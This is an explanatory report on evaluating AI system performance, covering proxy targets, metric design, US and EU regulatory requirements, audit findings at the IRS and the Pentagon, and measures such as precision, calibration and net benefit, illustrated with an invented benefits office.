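# Measuring whether AI systems achieve their objectives: performance metrics, proxies and comparison with alternatives

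## What does it mean for an AI system to achieve its objective?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to choose cases for inspection, forecast demand, answer questions from the public and draft documents. Predictive systems take the recorded facts of a case and return a number or category, such as the probability that a borrower will miss a payment. Generative systems produce text, images or computer code. Measuring the performance of either kind means finding out whether it serves the purpose for which the organisation bought or built it, and whether something else would serve that purpose better.

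The word "objective" has two meanings in this field. Managers use it for the intended goal, which is a change in the world, such as fewer unpaid loans. Engineers use it for the training objective, a mathematical quantity that a computer minimizes or maximizes while fitting a model to data. The two need separate names because a system can do very well on the training objective without making progress toward the intended goal.

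### From the goal to the outcome

Consider an invented benefits office that receives 10,000 claims a month. Of these, 500 contain an overpayment, meaning that the claimant gets more than the rules allow. Staff can check 1,000 claims a month, and their present way of choosing them finds 300 of the overpayments. A model that ranks all the claims by risk, and fills the same 1,000 places from the top of its ranking, finds 350. A thousand claims drawn at random would contain about 50, so both methods do far better than chance. (A real office would not know the figure of 500, because it learns the truth only about the claims that it checks. The example simply stipulates it.)

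Six things lie on the way from what this office wants to what its claimants experience.

| Term | Meaning | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | The change in the world that the organisation wants the system to bring about | The office loses less money to overpayments, and people who claimed correctly come to no harm |
| Construct | A quality that nobody can observe directly | Whether a claim really is overpaid |
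| Target variable | The recorded quantity that a predictive model learns to predict | Whether an officer recorded an overpayment at a past check |
| Training objective | The mathematical quantity that training minimises or maximises | The average penalty for wrong predictions on past claims |
| Metric | A defined procedure that turns observations of a system into a number for judging it | The count of overpayments among the 1,000 claims that the model ranks highest |
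| Outcome | What happens to the people or processes that the system should affect | Money recovered, payments corrected, claimants questioned |

The step from goal to construct fails when the construct leaves out part of the goal. "Overpaid" doesn't cover claimants who receive too little, so if the office cares about them as well, it has excluded them from the project before any work with data begins.

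The recorded target variable can differ from the construct it is meant to represent. An officer who misses an overpayment records the claim as correct, and the model is then trained on that record as if it were true. The target variable is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard, slow or impossible to measure. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that wants to know who is creditworthy and instead predicts the probability of a missed loan payment.

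A proxy can also stand in for another proxy. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) follows a project at CarCorp, a pseudonym for a company that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, known as "leads". The company wanted to sell better leads. Its staff defined a good lead as one that a dealer could finance, then chose dealers' past decisions as a proxy for that. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, with a cutoff of 500. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, the model's accuracy was at best slightly better than a coin flip, and the company halted the project. Even a successful model would have predicted who had a credit score above 500, which is three substitutions away from the quality of a lead.

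Nobody at CarCorp made an obviously foolish choice, and the pressures that changed the target seem to be ordinary ones. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose what to predict. Several would not continue a project if its predictive performance fell below a firm cutoff. They were more flexible about validity, the degree to which evidence supports treating a measurement as a measurement of the intended construct. One of them, working on complications of diabetes, first tried to predict a heart condition, found it hard, and switched to kidney function. The project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and the data scientist said that a model for clinical use would need more care. The interviews show one way that ease of prediction, which has no bearing on the goal, can end up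 deciding the target, but fifteen people recruited through the researchers' professional networks are not enough to show how common such switches are. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) propose that organisations consider validity first, while they are still deciding whether to build a predictive tool at all.

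The training objective goes wrong when it weights errors differently from how much they matter to the organisation's decisions. Log loss is a common training objective. If the model gives a claim the probability *p* of an overpayment, the penalty is −ln(*p*) when the record shows an overpayment and −ln(1 − *p*) when it shows none, and training aims to minimise the average penalty. A claim rated at 0.9 therefore adds a penalty of about 0.11 if there was an overpayment and about 2.30 if there was not. The formula does not include the size of the overpayment or the limit of 1,000 checks. A model can lower its average penalty by better distinguishing very safe claims from fairly safe ones, even though the office would check neither.

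*All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (2025) analyses this problem mathematically for sequential decisions, and derives the conditions a predictive model must meet for decisions based on it to be optimal. These conditions differ from the usual standard of predictive accuracy. The paper acknowledges that building a model directly from them can be impractical in large systems, and suggests fitting the model to the data in the ordinary way, then adjusting it to improve the decisions.

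A metric can overstate how well a model performs. Passi and Barocas point out that test records usually come from the same process as training records, so the score measures how well the model predicts what was recorded, even if the record is wrong. If officers have always overlooked one type of overpayment, a model that also overlooks it will not get a lower score.

Finally, a good score on a metric leads to no good outcome if people ignore the system's output or act on it badly. From 2012 to 2023, the education department of the US state of Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used over 40 facts about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 to estimate the probability of graduating on time. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what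 the schools did in response. Without such records, data on accuracy cannot show whether a score led to help for a pupil. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of its data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. In the version published in 2025, Perdomo and colleagues question how much predictions about individuals add where deep inequality drives the results, even if the predictions are highly accurate and effective interventions exist.

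Generative systems go through much the same steps, although the middle ones differ. If the benefits office put a chatbot on its website, the goal might be that claimants fill in their forms correctly, and the construct might be helpfulness. Developers commonly train such a system first to predict the next piece of text and later to increase a reward, a number that represents how much raters would prefer an answer. An answer that raters prefer can still direct a claimant to the wrong form.

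### Rewarding A while hoping for B

The gap between what an organisation wants and what it measures is much older than AI. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, published the classic account in 1975. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), describes a health insurance division that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. People who received too little complained, but those who received too much tended to keep quiet. The firm also tracked the share of claims paid within two days, which discouraged staff from writing to a doctor to clear up a doubt. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

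Kerr partly blames managers' preference for simple, quantifiable standards and the fact that some parts of a job are easier to see than others. He also observes that firms seldom evaluate the programmes they pay for, because the people who would normally evaluate them are often the ones who introduced them. The same conflict of interest arises when the team that bought an AI system reports on its success. Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it, is a related idea.

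His evidence is a collection of examples, some of which are weaker than they seem. In one Florida county, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent, and 570 of the 598 proceedings completed in 1993 ended in a verdict of incapacity. A reader cannot tell how much the fees affected these verdicts without knowing how many of the 598 people really were incapacitated.

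*On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) argues that organisations often have to serve contradictory goals at once, and that an apparently inconsistent reward system can be a sensible way to do so. In its example, a police force officially fights crime, but much of its useful activity resembles social work, and rewarding only the official part would harm both the force and the public. The paper favours teaching people to handle inconsistent demands over trying to remove the inconsistency. This argument is reasonable where people do the work, but it applies poorly to a model trained to minimise a single number, because something else, such as a second metric or the judgement of the officers who receive the list, has to supply whatever the number leaves out.

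### Three claims and the evidence for each

People who say an AI system "works" may mean that the model predicts well, that the system meets its specification, or that the organisation serves its goal better than before. At the benefits office, any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

The office can test how well the model predicts by comparing its predictions with records. It can take claims from past months that were not used in training, have the model rank them, and count the overpayments among the top 1,000. The figure of 350 is evidence of this kind. The office can obtain it without sending any letters or knowing how well its present method works.

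A system includes the model, the data feed, the screen on which officers read the list, and the rules about what they do next. The specification might require that the ranking cover every type of claim, that it arrive on the first working day of the month, and that no payment stop without an officer's decision. Evaluators can check whether the system meets its specification by testing each requirement and examining logs of what happened in use. Even if the model's predictions are excellent, the system fails this test if the data feed leaves out new claimants. A system can also meet every requirement and still be useless if whoever wrote the specification asked for the wrong thing.

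To judge whether the system serves the goal better, the office needs a comparator, which is the alternative it measures the system against. Here the comparator is the present method. With the same 1,000 checks a month, the model's list finds 350 overpayments and the present method finds 300, so staff using the model check 650 correct claims instead of 700. If the present method had found 400, the same model would have been worse than the method it replaced, and the office could not have learned this from the model's test results alone.

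The office set out to lose less money, and the 50 extra overpayments do not show that the system achieves this. The overpayments on the model's list add up to more money than those on the present list only if their average is more than six-sevenths (about 86%) of the present list's average. It could easily be lower, because log loss treats small and large overpayments alike. Finding an overpayment also does not guarantee that the office gets the money back. To know what the system changed, the office would have to compare what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same claims without the system.

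### The assumption that the system works

Public debate about AI often skips all three claims. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers, journalists and policymakers tend to assume that deployed systems work, and go straight to asking whether they are fair, explainable or open to misuse. Audits of hiring software, for instance, concentrate on whether it selects enough people from protected groups and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the product. They argue that the question of whether a product works should come first, because a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its costs.

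It is hard to define what it means for an AI system to "work". Fitness for the intended use is not enough, because some intended uses are impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. A vendor's claims may set too low a bar, and the expectations of everyone affected cover much more than performance. Even a product's specification can be unclear, as with Amazon's facial recognition service. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran the service at its default setting, it falsely matched 28 members of the US Congress with mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, but its own marketing had used 80% or 85%, and the advice to go higher was in manuals that users did not read. Whether the product worked as specified depends on which of those documents counts as the specification.

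Raji and colleagues sort 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication. The cases come from a public repository of incidents and controversies, so they illustrate how systems fail but can't be used to estimate how often. They also predate the general use of chatbots. Official bodies had begun to ask whether AI works by then too. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, asks how anyone knows that AI is working appropriately.

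Two of the cases bear directly on an office that selects people for checking. In Britain, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for cheating in 58,459 English language tests, and classed 58% of them as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas without knowing how many of the findings were wrong, and it lacked the expertise to validate them. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the roughly 34,000 tests classed as invalid, between about 340 and about 10,000 of them were classed wrongly.

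In Michigan, an automated system called MiDAS falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of those accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Even with the better method, the invented benefits office will check 650 correct claims a month. If a check means that an officer reads a file, those claimants may never notice, but if it means that payments stop until they prove their case, the harm to them could outweigh the gain from finding 50 more overpayments.

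## How do organisations set performance metrics, and what do the rules ask of them?

The benefits office can decide what counts as success before it sees any results. If it waits, it will be choosing a standard for a system that people have already spent months building, and it will nearly always be able to find a number that makes the system look good. To set metrics in advance, the office first states its goal as an outcome. It then chooses indicators, adds measures of possible harm, sets thresholds, makes someone responsible for each measure, and agrees which results would end the project.

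### From a goal to a set of numbers

"Use AI to find overpayments" is a poor goal because the office achieves it as soon as it starts using the model. A better goal states an outcome, meaning a change outside the project, that anyone can check later. For example, the office could aim to lose less money to overpayments within a year than it does now, after subtracting the cost of the checks and the system, without making people who claimed correctly wait longer for their money.

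The office then needs a component indicator for one part of the system, here the ranking model; a system indicator for the whole system; and an outcome indicator for what happened to the money and the claimants. Outcomes matter most, but they take longer to measure, since recovering an overpayment can take months, and they don't show where a fault lies. If the model ranks well and the list arrives complete and on time, but the office recovers no more money than before, the model may be finding small overpayments or the office may be failing to collect what it finds. Without the component and system indicators, the office could spend a year improving a model that already ranked well. GAO's 2021 framework recommends linking the levels in a similar way, by tracing requirements from the needs of the mission down to the component that meets them.

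A system can do well at all three levels and still cause damage that none of the indicators measures. An organisation can watch for such damage with guardrail metrics, which must not get worse while it improves another metric. An online shop that redesigns a page to raise sales might track page loading time and how many customers return their purchases. The benefits office might track how long people who claimed correctly wait for payment after a check, and what share of its recovery decisions are reversed on appeal.

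The number of correct claims that officers check would be useless as a guardrail here. The office always makes 1,000 checks, so this number is 1,000 minus the overpayments found, and it has to fall from 700 to 650 when the main metric rises from 300 to 350. A guardrail must be able to get worse while the main metric improves. Waiting time can do that, because officers who find more overpayments may well take longer over every file.

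The rule "must not get worse" also needs a margin. Monthly figures vary by chance, so a measure that the system doesn't affect will look worse than before about half the time. With three such measures that vary independently, at least one will look worse in seven months out of eight (1 − ½³), and staff will learn to ignore the warnings. The office could instead treat waiting time as worse only when it rises by more than two days, provided its claimants can bear waiting an extra two days.

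The threshold for the main metric can come from costs. Suppose that the model costs as much each month as the office recovers from 20 average overpayments, and that the overpayments on both lists have the same average size. The model must then find 320 overpayments a month to pay for itself, and the office might set the threshold at 330 to be safe. If each of 1,000 checks has a 30% probability of finding an overpayment, the monthly count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14.5. A model no better than the present method would reach 330 in about 2% of months, while a model that finds 350 on average would fall short of 330 in about 9% of months. A higher threshold makes the office less likely to accept a model that is no better but more likely to reject one that is, so the choice depends on which mistake would cost the office more.

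The 2% figure holds only for a single test with a threshold that the office set beforehand. If the office tried the useless model in six months and reported only the best month, the chance of reaching 330 at least once would be about 12%. If it set the threshold after looking at the results, it could pick one that the model had passed.

Each number also needs an owner, a named person who answers for measuring it correctly and for raising the alarm. The team that built the model can reasonably own the component indicator. It should not own the outcome, because of the conflict of interest that Kerr described. The office's plan might look like this:

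| Level | Indicator | Decided before the test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Overpayments among the 1,000 claims that the model ranks highest | At least 330 in the test month | Head of the data team |
| System | Arrival of a complete list on the first working day | Every month | Operations manager |
| System | Payments that stop without an officer's decision | None | Operations manager |
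| Outcome | Money recovered, less the cost of the checks and the system | More than under the present method | Finance director |
| Guardrail | Wait for payment after a check, for people who claimed correctly | At most two days longer than now | Head of claimant services |
| Guardrail | Share of recovery decisions reversed on appeal | At most one percentage point above the present share | Legal adviser |

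The last step is to write down which results would stop the project. The office might agree to abandon the model if it finds fewer than 300 overpayments in the test, to allow one more test if it finds between 300 and 329, and to suspend the system immediately if any payment stops without an officer's decision. A rule agreed in advance is easier to apply than one proposed after the results arrive, when the office has already spent money and managers have made promises.

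A stopping rule based on accuracy alone would not detect faulty records, because a model can score well against them. The office could have experienced officers re-examine a sample of past checks, after agreeing how many missed overpayments would make the records unfit for training.

### Guidance from GAO and NIST

Performance is one of the four principles in GAO's framework, alongside governance, data and monitoring, and it has nine practices. Four concern the system's components. The organisation lists them with their specifications, defines metrics for them, tests each one against its metrics, and considers whether its outputs suit the setting where people will use them. Three more cover documentation, metrics and testing for the system as a whole. In the last two, the organisation looks for biases and other social harms, and decides how people will supervise the system.

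The most useful part of the framework is its questions for auditors. They should ask who developed the metrics, what justifies the choice, and how far the metrics agree with the system's goals and constraints, including ethical and legal ones. They should also ask what testing the organisation did to find errors and limitations, who was responsible for it, and how far people affected by the outputs can test the system themselves. As well as reviewing documents, GAO wants auditors to collect the models and code, run test cases, and see whether they can reproduce the results, including precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that the system flags).

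A system can score well overall even if its errors fall mainly on one group of people, so GAO suggests measuring accuracy separately for each demographic group. The right amount of supervision depends on the consequences of the decision. A person may make every decision with the system's advice, watch the system and take over when something goes wrong, or leave it to act alone. The benefits office has chosen to have a person make every decision to stop payments, which is appropriate because stopping them can leave someone without money for rent.

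GAO wants metrics to be precise, consistent and reproducible, but a bad proxy can be all three. CarCorp's credit-score cutoff was perfectly reproducible but a poor proxy for the quality of a lead. To catch such a case, an auditor would have to use their own judgement in answering the question about agreement with goals. None of the nine practices includes comparing the system with the method it replaced.

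The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, comes closer to such a comparison in its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *Manage*, part of an online playbook for applying the framework, acknowledges that AI may not be the right solution for a given task. MANAGE 1.1 has the organisation determine whether a system achieves its intended purpose and whether to go ahead with developing or deploying it. MANAGE 2.1 has the organisation also consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods", but as a way to reduce possible harm. An organisation could therefore follow MANAGE 2.1 without finding out whether a simpler method would do the job better. Elsewhere in the playbook, NIST suggests recording how the organisation will monitor metrics such as accuracy after deployment.

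Neither framework is legally binding. GAO's gives auditors criteria for assessing an agency, and organisations adopt NIST's voluntarily. NIST is revising version 1.0 of its framework and plans to update the playbook afterwards. In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US tax service, was still citing version 1.0, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*.

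### Rules that bind

US federal agencies have binding instructions on AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises them on the president's behalf. OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, April 2025) applies to executive agencies, including independent regulators. It does not cover companies, state governments or AI in national security systems, and it creates no rights for the public.

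The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including detecting fraud in government services and deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit. An official who disagrees about a use must say so in writing. If the invented office were a US federal agency, its model would probably come under these rules. Choosing whom to check can have a material effect if payments stop during the check, although the office could argue that its list only determines which files an officer checks, and that the officer's findings are the basis for any decision.

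Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the real-world outcomes it expects. If the agency can't inspect a vendor's model, it has to test from outside, for instance by sending queries and studying the answers. It must also complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and any savings, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who had no part in development must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. OMB separately encourages agencies to make sure that vendors have not trained their models on the test data, which would inflate the scores.

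The assessment must consider the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". For the invented office, this would mean comparing the model's 350 overpayments with the present method's 300, which neither GAO's performance practices nor NIST's two items require. But an agency may support the benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so it can comply without giving a number. It also has to compare the model only with the existing process, so a model that beats that process would pass even if a cheap checklist did equally well.

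OMB also wants agencies to update these assessments using "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes", but it does not define the phrase. The sensible reading is that an agency should predict and measure outcomes such as money recovered, because an officer's record of a past check is only a step towards them. An agency in a hurry could still accept the record as an adequate target.

The memorandum also requires an agency to safely discontinue a high-impact use that does not follow the minimum practices, and to have a plan for discontinuing one that is "not performing at an appropriate level". OMB lets the agency decide what that level is.

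In the European Union, the AI Act (2024) covers companies as well as public bodies, and authorities can enforce it with fines. Most of its duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. A European version of the invented office would therefore probably be covered, and it would also have the provider's duties if it built the model itself.

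Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to state what the system is designed to optimise for and why the performance metrics are appropriate. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. But the Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate" accuracy, and these provisions do not require a comparison with the existing method, so a provider could declare its accuracy honestly, document everything, and still sell a system that does worse than the officers it replaces.

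These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to uses such as benefits from August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved the start date for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

### What auditors found

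Like the invented office, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses AI to help choose which cases its staff should work on. In September 2026, TIGTA reported on five such systems, all in use and classed as high-impact. ExecutiveGov reports that two had no documented impact assessment and that the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than OMB's memorandum. The deadline for following the memorandum's rules had passed in April 2026. The IRS promised to complete the assessments by November 2026 for systems it described as "currently deployed", although the memorandum requires agencies to discontinue uses that do not comply.

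Staff told the inspectors that they had checked their data and found it fit for use, but testing documents existed for only one of the five systems. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that the responsible unit agreed better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk but had not made it a priority. According to ExecutiveGov, all five systems drew on a data warehouse whose web page advised users not to rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions. Without the missing documents, an outsider can't tell whether the models choose cases well, and five systems from an inventory of 225 give little idea of the rest. The unit's managers had a partial excuse, because the Treasury had not sent them guidance on implementing the memorandum as of July 2026.

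Poor performance data limited the same agency's ability to tell whether its chatbots were operating effectively, according to a TIGTA finding reported in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026). *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026) reports that TIGTA recommended a process for measuring the accuracy of the chat applications in the IRS's automated collection service.

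The Pentagon works under softer rules. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, which include verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review published in October 2026, said the memo is "not a department instruction" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and four replied that the project's requirements did not match the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may excuse a few of these answers, but monitoring is easiest to plan early.

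EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents did expect continuous monitoring, and that all ten parts of the department had taken at least one step on governance. The survey dates from summer 2025, and GAO warned that ten cases cannot show how common the problems are among the department's 378 or more AI uses. The staff shortage is less open to doubt. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division in charge of the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April.

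The Netherlands Court of Audit had found similar gaps before any of these reviews. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), it surveyed 70 public bodies, which reported a total of 433 AI systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half of them.

Auditors found groundwork missing at both the IRS, which had a binding rule with a deadline, and the Pentagon, which had a memo of principles. A binding rule is evidently not enough on its own, because someone also needs the time and instructions to collect the evidence.

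### Counting tools, and how much evidence to ask for

These agencies can say roughly how many AI tools they have, but they know much less about what the tools achieve. OMB requires most agencies to list their AI uses every year, and FedScoop notes that the lists have contained gaps and errors for years. In its March 2026 review of the IRS, GAO found that the agency had no process for ensuring that its AI investments contribute to agency-wide goals. This finding supports critics who object that government AI programmes count tools instead of measuring public value. The number of tools goes up whenever an agency adopts one, even if the tool makes the service worse. An agency that reports this number as progress is rewarding adoption while hoping for better services, which is the kind of mistake Kerr described. Inventories are still a useful first step in an evaluation, because auditors need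 to know which systems exist.

OMB tells agencies to keep their risk management in proportion to the expected risk. If every tool needed full evidence, the IRS would have to complete 225 assessments, when it had not finished the ones for five of its most consequential systems, and reviewers would spend as long on software that sorts internal mail as on software that picks taxpayers for examination. OMB therefore reserves the minimum practices for high-impact uses, and lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Pilot projects are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency should still apply the practices where it can.

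This seems right in principle, but the agency classifies its own systems, so it decides what counts as small, and OMB gives no figure for "limited". In the invented office, a one-month pilot would still put 650 people who claimed correctly through a check, and any harm to them would be no less because the system was a pilot.

The amount of work needed to produce each piece of evidence is a better guide to what an organisation can leave out. The office might need only an afternoon to write down a goal, the present method's results and a stopping rule, so it can reasonably do all three even for a minor tool. An independent review and separate tests for each group of claimants take weeks of skilled work, and the office should save them for systems that can delay or stop someone's money.

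## Which numbers show how well a predictive system performs?

Suppose the benefits office runs the test it planned, and the 1,000 claims at the top of the model's ranking contain 350 overpayments. The model has passed its threshold of 330, but the office also needs to know what errors the model made. A claim can be overpaid or correct, and the model can flag it for a check or not, so each claim has four possible results.

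| | Overpaid claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the claim | 350 (true positives) | 650 (false positives) | 1,000 |
| Model leaves it alone | 150 (false negatives) | 8,850 (true negatives) | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix, and many common performance measures are ratios calculated from its cells. The model finds 350 of the 500 overpayments, so its recall is 70%. Of the 1,000 claims on its list, 350 are overpaid, so its precision is 35%. Specificity, the share of correct claims that the model leaves off its list, is 8,850/9,500, or about 93%. Accuracy, the share of all claims that the model classifies correctly, is (350 + 8,850)/10,000, or 92%. The example assumes that the model missed 150 overpayments, but a real office would not know this number.

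### Accuracy and the base rate

An accuracy of 92% is worse than the 95% that a rule flagging nothing would score, since that rule would get all 9,500 correct claims right. It would score so high because the base rate, the share of all cases that are positive, is only 5%. Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the shares of positive and negative claims: 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 93.2% = 92%. Specificity therefore counts 19 times as much as recall here.

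Compared with flagging nothing, each overpayment on the list adds one right answer and each false alarm removes one. The model's list has 350 overpayments and 650 false alarms, so it gets 300 fewer answers right, which lowers accuracy by three percentage points. Any list with a precision below 50% will have lower accuracy than an empty one, even if the office is willing to make two needless checks to find one overpayment.

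Precision depends on the base rate too. The model flags 70% of overpaid claims and about 6.8% of correct ones. At those rates, if 2,000 of the 10,000 claims were overpaid, it would find 1,400 overpayments and raise about 550 false alarms, for a precision of 72%. If only 20 were overpaid, it would find 14 and raise about 680 false alarms, for a precision of 2%. A supplier that tested the same model on a file where half the claims were overpaid could truthfully report a precision of 91%. A buyer who sees such a figure should first ask for the base rate in the test data.

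Some real tasks have very low base rates. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a model to detect fraudulent changes to the bank details it uses to pay veterans' benefits. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026) reports the department's figure of one or two fraudulent changes in every 1,000. A program that never flagged anything would be at least 99.8% accurate but would stop no thefts.

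### Ranking and calibration

The limit of 1,000 checks is only one possible cutoff in the model's ranking. A longer list would raise recall but also flag more correct claims. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the share of correct claims flagged, for every possible cutoff. The area under this curve (AUC, or AUROC) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen overpaid claim higher than a randomly chosen correct one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

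The AUC measures the whole ranking, although the office acts only on the top of it. There are 500 × 9,500 = 4.75 million possible pairs of an overpaid and a correct claim. In 65% of them, only the overpaid claim is on the list, so the model has ordered the pair correctly. In 2%, only the correct claim is on the list. In the remaining 33%, both claims are on the list or both are off it. The order within these pairs doesn't matter to an office that checks every claim on the list and no others, but depending on that order, the AUC can be anywhere between about 0.65 and 0.98. Two models that each find 350 overpayments could therefore have very different AUCs.

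The AUC also does not reflect the size of the probabilities, because it depends only on their order. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but a surgeon who relied on the reduced probabilities would advise against advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk.

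Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, which the AUC does not measure. Of the claims to which a well-calibrated model gives a 20% probability of overpayment, about 20% turn out to be overpaid. The crudest check compares the total number of observed cases with the sum of the predicted probabilities. If the probabilities for all 10,000 claims add up to 400 and there are 500 overpayments, the ratio of observed to expected cases is 1.25, and the model underestimates the risk on average. Van Calster and colleagues calculated a ratio of 1.23 for the ADNEX model on the records of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. It had an AUC of 0.91 on the same women, so it ranked them well, but its probabilities were too low on average.

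The predicted and observed totals can match even if the model overestimates some risks and underestimates others. A calibration plot reveals these errors by showing the observed frequency at each level of predicted probability. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues prefer the plot to any single summary number. They also describe a much stricter standard, under which the probabilities are right for every combination of characteristics, but consider it unachievable in practice.

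A model can be well calibrated without being useful. If 5% of claims are overpaid, a model that rates every claim at 5% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the office choose which ones to check. An office that always checks the 1,000 highest-rated claims can use a badly calibrated model as long as it ranks the claims correctly. The office needs good calibration when it uses the probabilities themselves, for instance to check every claim rated above 10%. If the model halved every probability, a claim with a true risk of 18% would be rated 9% and wouldn't be checked.

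Some measures combine ranking and calibration in one number. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which counts as 1 for an overpaid claim and 0 for a correct one. A perfect model scores 0. The useless model that rates every claim at 5% scores 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which looks nearly perfect only because overpayments are rare. A single Brier score therefore means little, but Brier scores are useful for comparing models on the same data.

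### Net benefit

A model can do better than another on one of these measures and worse on a different one. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals, cites a comparison of two models for predicting prostate cancer. The model with the better AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor could not tell from these results which model would lead to better decisions. The doctor would also need to consider how much harm each kind of mistake does.

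Net benefit weighs the value of finding overpayments against the loss from checking correct claims. Let *B* be the value to the office of finding an overpayment, and *C* the loss from checking a correct claim, including any harm to the claimant. If a claim has probability *q* of being overpaid, the expected value of checking it is *qB* − (1 − *q*)*C*. Let *p* be the probability at which this expected value is zero, so that checking is worthwhile only above *p*. Then *pB* = (1 − *p*)*C*, and therefore *C*/*B* = *p*/(1 − *p*).

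The value of the whole list is TP × *B* − FP × *C*, where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Dividing by *B* and by the total number of claims, *N*, gives

Net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

For the office, TP/*N* is 0.035 and FP/*N* is 0.065. The result depends heavily on *p*.

| Probability at which a check becomes worthwhile (*p*) | Needless checks that the office would accept per overpayment found | Net benefit of the list |
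|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.028 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.019 |
| 35% | 1.9 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.03 |

A net benefit of 0.028 per claim means that, over 10,000 claims, the list is worth as much as finding 278 overpayments with no needless checks. At 50% the net benefit is −0.03, so the list does more harm than good. This matches the three-point loss in accuracy found earlier when comparing the model with an empty list, because accuracy also gives a needless check the same weight as a missed overpayment.

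*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that net benefit is positive exactly when precision is higher than *p*. The office's precision is 35%, so its net benefit reaches zero when *p* is 35%. A model does better than acting on every case exactly when the share of positives among the cases it doesn't flag is lower than *p*. For the office, that share is 150/9,000, or 1.7%. Its list is therefore better than both checking nobody and checking everybody if *p* is between 1.7% and 35%.

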